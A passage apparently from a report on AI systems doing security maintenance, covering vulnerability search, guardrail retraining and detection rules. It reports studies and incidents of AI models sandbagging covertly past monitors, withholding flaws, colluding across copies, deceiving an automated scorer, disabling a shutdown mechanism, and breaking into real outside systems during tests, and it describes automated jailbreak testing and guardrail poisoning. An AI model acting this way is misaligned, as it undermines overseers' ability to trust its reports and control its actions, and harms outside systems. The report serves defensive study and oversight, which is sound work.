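Programming once seemed more resistant to sandbagging, but OpenAI's results suggest that this may not last. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes stated an intention to underperform but then wrote correct code. On OpenAI's software benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't sandbag even when instructed to, but Astra did.

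OpenAI also tested whether its monitors could catch the models sandbagging. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, instructions to sandbag reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On the software benchmark, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

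Part of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which sees more than the reasoning, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice test. A wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. On the software benchmark, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, and 2.1% when Astra was told to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

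This is a large change from 2025, when Anthropic wrote that people would notice the sandbagging it was seeing in research tasks. But OpenAI's experiment measures what Astra can do on request, and a model that can sandbag on request may never do so on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

### Underperformance nobody asked for

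The evidence for unprompted sandbagging is much weaker. *Model Organisms of Sandbagging in the Wild* describes an experiment with 494 medical questions, each asked in two versions. In one version, the user also mentioned something like stealing charity donations. After the researchers removed refusals and answers that dwelt on ethics, models still gave the apparent wrongdoers shorter answers with fewer points, though the advice was no less accurate.

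The effects were small and inconsistent, and the researchers aren't sure they count as sandbagging, because a model might be partly refusing without saying so. The researchers found no similar effect in a few small programming experiments. If the effect did carry over to maintenance, the model would likely describe each flaw it listed correctly but leave some flaws out.

Researchers disagree about why, in a more worrying case, some models did worse on mathematics tests after reading that high scores would affect their deployment. According to the essay on warning shots, DeepSeek R1 often took this as an instruction to underperform, which would make its low scores the result of a misunderstanding. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues argue in *Why Did My Model Do That?* that investigators need to separate scheming from confusion because the two need different fixes. In the comments on that piece, a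 researcher who had worked on a more extensive study of OpenAI's o3 objected to explaining o3's behaviour as confusion. In that study, o3 seemed to underperform at least partly to avoid consequences for its deployment or to keep its abilities.

Developers also search for sandbagging in ordinary test records. *Sandbagging*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how another Claude model scored 1,000 transcripts for signs such as deliberate inaccuracy. This can catch clumsy sandbagging, but the blue team's experience with Cedar suggests it could miss careful attempts and wrongly flag a model that only has strange habits.

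There are suspicions that Astra sandbags unprompted, but no one has published a measurement of it. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that the model is sandbagging on safety work it doesn't like. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, down from 0.36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Falsifying data is more like sabotage than underperformance, but it would do similar damage to a maintenance team's work. Apollo cautions that low rates of misbehaviour aren't strong evidence about Astra either way, because the model so often recognises when it is being tested.

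### Collusion between models

Most experiments on collusion are artificial. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, the agents were instructed or trained to collude. Earlier detectors had seemed close to solving the problem, but they may have detected the instructions rather than the collusion. The researchers therefore gave every agent the same instructions and let each one decide whether to collude. At a 1% false alarm rate, a probe caught 45% of the attempts.

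*More than Independent* (2026) describes a quiz game whose rules forbade copies of a model to share answers. Nobody told the copies that the other players were copies too. Some shared answers anyway, by making similar guesses about where to leave and look for them. Across five models, the average rate of collusion rose from 17% in pairs to 56% in groups of 128. Groups that mixed models colluded less than the results for each model alone would predict. That is a reason to use a different model as the reviewer, even where that does little to reduce correlated error. But sharing quiz answers is very different from approving a dangerous patch, and the game gave players an obvious reason to share.

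METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to deceive the automated scorer. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

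The agents' job wasn't to check each other, so the incident doesn't strictly meet the definition of collusion used here. It does show that agents can cooperate against their operator on a large scale without being told to. The setting was unusual, though, since the agents were working on hacking tasks and many had no legitimate way to succeed.

### How much is ordinary error?

A sceptic could reasonably say that nearly all the failures seen so far have ordinary causes. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?* attributes models' behaviour to their data, training goals, design, surrounding software and context. The essay on warning shots lists ten alarming cases that had benign explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but the models stopped disabling it once the researchers made clear that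 the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems.

In another case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to improve a prompt so that an older model, GPT-3.5, would do better at mathematics problems. They gave it a set of problems to check its progress, and it often cheated by copying material from that set into its solution. It stopped cheating when the researchers made it write down after each step whether it was at risk of doing so. A company that treated every such failure as deliberate sabotage would waste money on elaborate defences when a clearer instruction would be enough.

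The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain this way, because METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their assigned tasks. Anthropic has also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Neither shows that models are sandbagging on maintenance work, and the sceptic may still be right about most everyday failures.

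Some checks work only if mistakes are unintentional. A filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them will stop a confused model, but a model that is trying to do damage will look for a way around it. Asking a model to explain a mistake helps only if the explanation is true. A second copy of the model may catch careless errors, but it can't be trusted to report its own collusion with the first. AI control is research on getting useful work from a model that may be acting against its users.

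A company could start with cheap checks and add stronger ones if it finds evidence of bad intent, but it may not be able to find that evidence in time. *Model Incrimination* (2026) offers six practice environments for investigating why models misbehave. Such investigations usually begin with the model's written reasoning, so they become harder as models write less of it down. The model's motives hardly matter for some tasks, such as finding a crash that an engineer then reproduces. They do matter when a model reports that it found no more flaws, because that report is weak evidence unless the model was trying to find them.

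## Threat discovery

AI systems already do much of threat discovery, the first stage of security maintenance. They look for flaws in the software an AI system runs on and for new ways to bypass its guardrail.

### Searching software for flaws

A large program can have millions of lines of code, too many for a model to read at once. Engineers therefore run the model inside a harness, a program that divides up the work and gives the model tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a harness in which Claude maps the code, starts several copies of itself to search different parts, sorts through their findings and writes reports. Another tool identifies likely targets of an attack so that the search can start there.

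Anthropic (2026) also publishes a dashboard of flaws that Claude has found in open-source software. One of them, in the encryption library NSS, is simple enough to show how a search works. When two computers open an encrypted connection, they agree on optional features called extensions. NSS had room for 22 extensions, but a connection could use 23. An AI system could find such a flaw in five steps:

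1. It reads the code and notices that a list has 22 places, while another part of the program can add 23 entries.
2. It forms a hypothesis: a connection that uses every extension will write the last entry past the end of the list, over memory that belongs to something else.
3. It builds an input that should trigger the error, in this case a connection with all 23 extensions.
4. It runs the program on that input, with a tool that detects memory errors, to confirm the hypothesis.
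5. It writes a report with the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, an estimate of its severity and often a suggested patch.

Many hypotheses fail at the fourth step. Another part of the program might limit connections to 20 extensions, so the list never overflows. Or the flaw may be real, but the input the model built to trigger it is faulty. Nothing happens in either case when the program runs, so a model that gives up too early will drop a real flaw without reporting it.

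### Searching for ways past a guardrail

Companies find new attacks on their guardrails by studying live traffic and by running their own attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic used these cases to strengthen its safeguards.

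An AI system can read far more traffic than a team of analysts. It can group suspicious conversations that use the same trick and summarize them for an analyst, who then checks the summary against the originals. Conversations that a guardrail has flagged mostly resemble known attacks, so someone also has to search the traffic it let through to find new tricks.

With the lenient setting in the earlier example, the guardrail let through almost 99,900 requests a day, including 40 attacks. A reviewer would have to read about 7,500 of those requests, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. This would take a person weeks. A model could do it quickly, but the disguise that got an attack past the guardrail might work on the model too.

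In automated attack-testing, one model writes disguised versions of requests that the guardrail should block, and a program sends them to a test copy of the whole system. Another model, the judge, decides whether each answer contains anything harmful. The attacking model then writes variations on the requests that got through.

Searching for attacks on a model is similar to searching software for flaws, but the results are harder to confirm. A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If an attack works once in 20 tries, five tries will miss it 77% of the time, and it takes about 60 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. A successful attack also gives no clear signal like a software crash, so a judge has to decide whether it worked. The judge can mistake a vague, useless answer for a harmful one, so a person should read some of the attacks judged successful before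 anyone drafts a rule against them.

### Project Glasswing and its disputed counts

The best public record of large-scale discovery by AI comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

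Anthropic itself searches open-source software, which anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The table gives its figures as of 2 November 2026.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

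A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that no one has reviewed yet. The outside firms try to reproduce each candidate they receive and judge how serious it is.

The 94.2% precision figure applies only to the candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws, so the 31,590 unreviewed candidates may be less reliable. Anthropic also sent most of the reports (3,225 of 5,087) directly to maintainers, without this review.

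A confirmed finding isn't always useful. Anthropic counts a bug as confirmed even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Claude's severity ratings were also less accurate than its claims that a bug existed. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical severity. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

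*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, reports far fewer fixes. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed. Each entry starts as a code that commits Anthropic to the details of a finding without revealing them, and Anthropic publishes the details later.

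The two counts are closer than they look. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down Garrity's count of the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, almost the same as the 5,087 reports that Anthropic counts, so the disagreement is about how many of these reports have led to a patch. Neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck explains the difference of 412, but delayed publication probably accounts for most of it. Anthropic's dashboard includes patches whose details are still secret, and the company normally waits about 45 days after a patch to publish its details, so that users have time to install it. Garrity's own research also suggests that 217 is too low,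 since he traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by searching other public records as well.

Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second entry for one of its own findings. On that definition, Claude often found the same flaw twice, and the number of findings overstates the number of flaws. This conflicts with Garrity's reading of the duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic stopped counting these duplicates as reports in November, which is partly why that month's total was lower than October's.

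BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a short summary of a Reuters report, gives a total of over 100,000 vulnerabilities for Project Glasswing as a whole between April and July. That total probably includes flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software, which the dashboard leaves out.

Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws it reported. Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws he traced. This could mean most of the flaws matter little, or maintainers fixed the important ones in time.

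### What curl made of 45 reports

On 5 November, Anthropic sent the curl project 45 vulnerability reports in one email. The reports came through OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects willing to receive reports no human has reviewed. Four days later, VulnCheck wrote that curl had published 34 of them. Of those 34, the maintainers had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity ones. They were still assessing the other nine.

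Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the maintainers' verdict on all 45 reports on 18 November.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Claude's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct findings, and 91% if any real problem counts. The 91% figure is close to the rate that Anthropic's outside firms report. The one completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

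The 11% partly reflects a recent decision by curl's maintainers to treat more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. Curl is also one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so it may have fewer serious flaws left to find than most. Even so, 80% of Anthropic's reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Stenberg concludes that Anthropic's reports were high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

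A company that hands threat discovery to an AI system should decide whether to count every real bug or only those an attacker could exploit.

### The burden on maintainers

Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that AI-assisted reports are now usually correct but much too wordy, and that curl can't ignore them without putting its users at risk. By 18 November the maintainers still hadn't dealt with 11 of the bugs in Anthropic's email.

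They had already changed their procedures to cope. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity. Outsiders can now help assess and fix these flaws, but attackers can read about them before a patch exists.

Some maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to rely on volunteers.

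Human review is also falling further behind. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. OSS Scanner avoids this queue by having maintainers check the candidates themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws.

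A company that searches the software its own AI systems run on could end up in the same position. If it finds 500 flaws a month and can fix only 50, it will accumulate a long list of ways into its own systems, which an intruder could steal instead of searching for flaws. The company could have the AI system rank its findings and release only as many as the engineers can handle, but someone would need to check the ranking, because the AI system could deliberately hide a serious flaw by placing it near the bottom.

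### A missed flaw looks like clean code

Curl's maintainers could tell which of the 45 reports were wrong by examining them, but a search that finds nothing produces no report to check.

On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Claude Mythos couldn't find any more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's search tool, Codex Security, showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on curl and sent in 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that curl's security team confirmed six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE, which sells such searches, but Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE began, and curl's own team judged the reports.

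*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for another 22 flaws in October. One was of high severity, a rating the curl project had given only twice since 2021. Some of the 22 may have entered the code after the August searches. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that AISLE has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or individual.

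There is no sign that Mythos or Codex Security was sandbagging. They probably overlooked the six flaws, or their harnesses didn't direct them to the right code. But a system that had found all six and withheld them would have given curl the same empty list.

Sandbagging does more damage in discovery than in other stages. A system that sandbags while writing a patch still produces a patch that engineers can attack, but one that sandbags while searching can omit a flaw and leave them nothing to test. If it finds 20 flaws and reports 19, and engineers confirm all 19, its precision is 100% and its record improves. The missing flaw stays in the program without the engineers knowing about it.

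Reviewing the reports more carefully wouldn't reveal this. The company needs an estimate of recall that doesn't depend on the searcher's own account of its work.

### Planting known flaws

Engineers can get such an estimate by planting flaws, called seeded flaws, in a copy of a program. If they plant 40 and the AI system reports 30 of them, its recall on the seeded flaws is 30/40, or 75%.

With only 40 flaws, luck makes a difference. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of recall that fits the result:

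Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found, n is the number of seeded flaws, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. If the system had found 300 of 400 seeded flaws, the interval would run from 71% to 79%.

The engineers can use the result to estimate how many real flaws are left. If the system also reported 90 real flaws, and its recall on real flaws is also 75%, the program had about 90/0.75 = 120 real flaws and the system missed about 30. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of 15 to 60 missed flaws.

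The average can also hide a serious weakness. The 30 seeded flaws that the system found might include 28 of the 30 memory errors but only two of the ten mistakes in permission checks. A company that cares most about permissions would then be relying on a search with 20% recall for those flaws.

Measuring recall with seeded flaws works only if the system finds them about as often as real ones. It fails if the system can recognise the seeds, for example because their style differs from the surrounding code or they are in lines changed the day before. A system could then appear thorough by reporting 38 of 40 seeds, for a measured recall of 95%, while withholding half the real flaws it found.

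Even an honest system may find artificial flaws easier to spot than real ones, so engineers have to choose them carefully. They could put back real flaws that the program's developers fixed years ago, but a model may remember the published fixes from its training. New flaws written by experts avoid this problem but cost more. If another copy of the same model writes the flaws, the model searching for them may recognise its own style. The engineers should also hide the code's change history and make sure the copy with the planted flaws never reaches users.

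A red team could test an AI system's search through live traffic in the same way, by adding 40 disguised attacks to a log and counting how many the system finds. The planted attacks would have to resemble those of real attackers, but the red team may not know the newest methods. The test is therefore likely to overestimate how well the system finds new kinds of attack.

### Comparing two searchers

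Another method uses two searchers and needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one searcher finds 60 flaws in a program and another finds 50, with 30 flaws on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's flaws, so its recall is probably about 50%. Its own 50 flaws should then be about half of the total:

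Estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together they found 80 different flaws, so about 20 remain.

This assumes that each searcher is no more likely to find a flaw the other found than one the other missed. But two AI systems with similar training may find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. In the table, the program always has 100 real flaws.

| | Independent searchers | Shared blind spots | Withheld flaws |
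|---|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| On the second list | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| On both lists | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Different flaws found | 80 | 65 | 60 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Estimated number left | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| Real number left | 20 | 35 | 40 |

Shared blind spots increase the overlap in findings, which makes the search look almost complete. The company expects to find two more flaws, but 35 remain.

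In the last column, the first searcher finds 60 flaws but withholds 20 that the second can't find, which also makes the estimate too low. If it had withheld 20 flaws at random, about ten of them would have been on the second list too, and the estimate would still be 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The method therefore still works if a searcher omits flaws at random, but not if it withholds flaws it correctly predicts the other will miss. Two copies of a model could probably predict each other's misses quite well.

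The estimate can also be too high. If engineers miss that ten pairs of reports describe the same flaws, the overlap falls from 30 to 20 and the estimated total rises to 150. Anthropic's 1,654 duplicates suggest that matching reports is hard at large scale.

The second searcher should be as different from the first as possible. As Gorbett and colleagues found with their probes, a model from another family may make many of the same mistakes. A human expert or a conventional tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs would be a better choice. Curl's experience suggests that a different harness can also help, although Fort doesn't explain what AISLE's system did differently.

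The curl searches can't provide their own estimate. In late August, Mythos found no flaws and AISLE found six, so there was no overlap and the formula would divide by zero. The curl project could conclude only that Mythos had missed flaws.

### Searches that went too far

An AI system can also search too aggressively. It has to attack a target to confirm a flaw, and it may attack one without permission.

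In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

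The company first saw the incidents mainly as operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

This is almost the opposite of sandbagging. Anthropic found no evidence that the models tried to hide anything or had a goal beyond completing the exercise. The tests differed from ordinary maintenance because the models were told to break into a target and ran without the usual safeguards. But a company that has an AI system attack its own software gives it similar instructions. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

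Cutting off the internet would have prevented these four incidents, but some searches need a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too. When a search needs a connection, the network should block access to every system not on an approved list, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

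Anthropic's investigation initially missed an incident. The company first had an AI system search about 141,000 test transcripts, which record what models did, and reported three incidents. The search missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to estimate recall precisely. The 95% Wilson interval is about 51% to 100%. The people who designed the scan also already knew about those four incidents.

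### What can run unattended

An AI system can safely read code, form hypotheses and test them unattended if it works on a copy of the program, on machines that can't reach outside systems. Most of its mistakes there only waste computing time. It can attack a test copy of a guardrail under the same conditions. A separate machine that the AI system can't change should rerun every input the AI system says will cause a crash. For memory errors, these reruns could replace much of the human review now holding up Anthropic's reports.

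People should still decide how serious a flaw is when that depends on how others use the program. They should also control how many reports go to outside maintainers. An AI system can send reports directly if the maintainers have asked for this, as curl's did, and if they can stop the reports at any time.

The AI system shouldn't decide on its own that a program is free of serious flaws or that a search can stop. How much an empty report is worth depends on recall. Suppose engineers think there is a 40% chance that a program contains one serious flaw, and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 75% chance of finding such a flaw, the chance that the program contains one falls to:

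0.40 × 0.25 / (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60) = 14%

If there is a 40% chance that a serious flaw exists, and an AI system with a 30% chance of finding it reports none, the chance falls to 32%. If the system withholds every serious flaw it finds, the chance stays at 40%, however many minor flaws it reports.

Someone other than the searcher therefore has to measure its recall. They should keep the seeded flaws secret, include the kinds that would do the most damage, and use new ones each time. They should repeat the measurement whenever the model or its harness changes, since either change can alter what the search misses. A company that can't do this can still use the AI system to find more flaws, but it shouldn't dismiss its human searchers or cancel outside audits just because the system has stopped finding them.

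## Drafting rules and patches

AI systems can now draft an update against a confirmed threat in hours, whether the update is a software patch, a detection rule or a set of training examples for a guardrail. Reviewers can read a draft and try to defeat it, which they can't do with a report that a search found nothing. But many AI-written drafts stop only the example that prompted them and leave the rest of the threat in place.

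### Training examples for a guardrail

Sangfor's staff used to label new examples and retrain the company's guardrail by hand. Since April 2026 they have mainly used a group of AI agents called SESG, short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails. Ming and colleagues describe how it responds to a new threat:

1. Sangfor's security staff confirm the threat, collect at least 30 examples and describe where harmful requests end and harmless ones begin.
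2. One agent writes about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
3. A second agent checks the examples and selects those that will teach the guardrail most.
4. A third agent retrains the guardrail and decides what to do with the result.

The first agent's method depends on the threat. If attackers are using a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, the agent works out how the disguise changes a sentence. It then makes the same changes to plain requests from a stock of over 100,000 that staff have already labelled as harmful or harmless. The labels still apply because the disguise doesn't change whether a request is harmful. The stock covers ten kinds of harm, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to recognise the disguise only in requests about explosives, for example.

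If the threat is a new kind of harm, such as help with gambling, the agent writes examples like the staff's and pairs them with harmless requests on the same subject. For instance, it might pair a request for a betting strategy with a request for help to stop betting. If all the harmless examples were about cooking, the guardrail could do well in training by blocking every mention of gambling.

The second agent compares each label with the staff's description, then runs each example through the live guardrail eight times. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong at least once or answers with low confidence. It also keeps some easy examples, because the guardrail's mistakes on a new threat tend to be of the same kind. The original guardrail caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, so most of the hard examples were harmful. A version trained on the hard examples alone wrongly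 blocked 8.8% of harmless gambling requests, compared with 1.5% for a version trained on the usual mix of hard and easy examples.

The third agent trains a fresh copy of the underlying model on the examples kept from every round so far. Starting afresh lets engineers discard a bad round completely. Depending on the new guardrail's scores, the agent passes it on for release, trains it further or asks for new examples. If the second attempt also fails, a person takes over.

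SESG dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats that arose in two months. Each took 16 hours, or 24 if the guardrail needed further training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Staff spent about two hours on each threat.

The table shows results for six of the threats, on test requests taken mostly from real traffic. The scores are F1 scores, which are high only if precision and recall are both high. The last column shows results for AdaptiveGuard, another guardrail that updates itself.

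| Threat | Sangfor's original guardrail | After SESG's update for this threat | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 18.8 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 86.4 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

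The updates did little damage to the guardrail's other abilities. After the sixth round, its scores had risen on five of six general safety benchmarks and fallen by 0.2 points on the other.

SESG failed on an attack in a language with little available training text. The models that write its examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet train the guardrail against attackers who spread a harmful question over a long conversation.

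### Why people still confirm each threat

SESG already helps find new kinds of harm. It compares each conversation with the ten most similar training examples and groups together conversations that are unlike anything in the guardrail's training data. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise.

Ming and colleagues had a human decide when to start each update, though they could have left this to the system, because human control keeps the starting examples clean and makes the system hard to poison. Poisoning means feeding misleading examples to a system that learns from them. For example, an attacker could send hundreds of harmful requests to an automatic system, which might create a new "harmless" category for them.

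AdaptiveGuard shows another weakness of automatic triggers. It adapts only when a detector flags a prompt as unusual, but false claims about which country owns a territory look like ordinary text, as does misinformation about physical harm. The detector flagged no examples of either threat, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to them. For the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20–60% of the examples. These results come from the developers of a competing system, but the weakness doesn't depend on the exact scores. An engineer who judged AdaptiveGuard by how often it updated could wrongly conclude that there were no new threats.

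*GuardrailAgent* describes a system that needs no human confirmation and also learns from its own misses. It checks both the prompts sent to the main model and the model's answers. If the answer check catches an attack that the prompt check missed, the system stores the prompt so it can compare later prompts with it. Starting with no stored attacks, it raised its detection rate from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. But it can't learn from attacks that get past both checks.

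The two hours of human work in SESG matter more than their length suggests, because the agent that writes the examples and the agent that checks them both use the staff's description. If the description of gambling leaves out lotteries, the first agent may write no examples about them, and the second will have no basis for requesting any.

The second agent can also raise the share of wrong labels, because it selects examples that the guardrail appears to get wrong. Suppose 80 of 4,000 examples still have the wrong label after the checks, and the live guardrail judges all 80 correctly. The agent will count these as the guardrail's mistakes and keep them all. If it keeps 2,400 examples in total, the share with wrong labels rises from 2% to 3.3%.

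### Detection rules

A detection rule is a written condition that a program checks against network traffic or a log of what a computer did. An engineer can read a rule line by line, unlike whatever a guardrail has learned from 4,000 examples, but may still find it hard to judge.

In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 open-weight models, which anyone can download, write rules for Snort, a program that scans network traffic for attacks. The models included versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek. The researchers gave each model a description of a network and its machines' known vulnerabilities, and sometimes working attack code. If Snort rejected a rule, the model could try to correct it.

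Of the 2,871 rules that the models wrote, 1,863 (65%) were valid, meaning that Snort accepted them. The large models did better, with 85% for DeepSeek-R1 70B and 87% for Llama 3.3 70B, but many of the valid rules had needed correction first. Snort's check is easy to run and independent of the models, but it doesn't test whether a rule detects the right thing.

The researchers took rules written by DeepSeek-R1 70B, removed those with obvious inventions, and asked ten experts to judge the rest. The experts judged only 37.5% correct and fit to deploy. One rule had a message about attacks on remote logins but searched for attacks on file sharing. Another watched the wrong port (the numbered channel a program uses on a network). Several were so general that they would have raised alarms about ordinary traffic.

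The experts became less critical and less confident as the networks grew. On the smallest network, they found fault 70% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. In the final scenario, they accepted the rule 60% of the time, with a confidence of 3.3. That rule may have been better, but their comments suggest that they were checking parts of it rather than the whole. The four experts with at least three years' experience were harder to satisfy, giving negative verdicts in 11 of 16 cases with an average confidence of 4. They found faults on large networks as well as small ones.

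Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but a company should be wary if its reviewers approve more rules as the rules become harder to understand. Most of the experts thought that if an approved rule missed an attack, the human reviewer would bear most of the responsibility. Reviewers who can't understand a rule would therefore be responsible for something they hadn't really checked.

The models in this experiment were well behind the best available in 2026. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *CTI-REALM*. They staged attacks on real computers, recorded the logs, and had each model work as an agent that read reports about the attack, explored the logs, tried out searches and wrote a rule. The final rule counted for 65% of the score and the steps leading to it for 35%.

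Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637 out of 1. On the final rule alone, it earned about 57% of the available points. The average score across all the models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers but only 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, where an agent often has to connect events from several logs. The gap also partly reflects task difficulty, since all the cloud tasks were hard, while many of the Linux tasks were easy.

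Both companies have since released more capable models, which would probably score higher. But even a high score might not show that a rule is broad enough. Each task's log contains one staged attack, and part of the score depends on how well the rule finds the traces of that attack, so a rule could score well and still miss a slightly different version. Another model, GPT-5-Mini, graded part of the work, although security researchers checked a sample of its grades.

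Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini a suggested workflow, tips for searching the logs and some templates, all written by experts. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, closing a third of the gap to the full GPT-5.

AI systems can also use existing rules as a guide when drafting new ones. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, which turns threat reports into rules in a common format called Sigma. AutoSigma finds a similar rule in a library and adapts it, while a second model criticises each version until it accepts one. The library may not contain a good match, since an earlier study cited in the paper found Sigma rules for only 60 of 193 known attack patterns. AutoSigma also depends on the reports being genuine, so an attacker who published a false one could steer both models towards the wrong rule.

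### Patches for hard vulnerabilities

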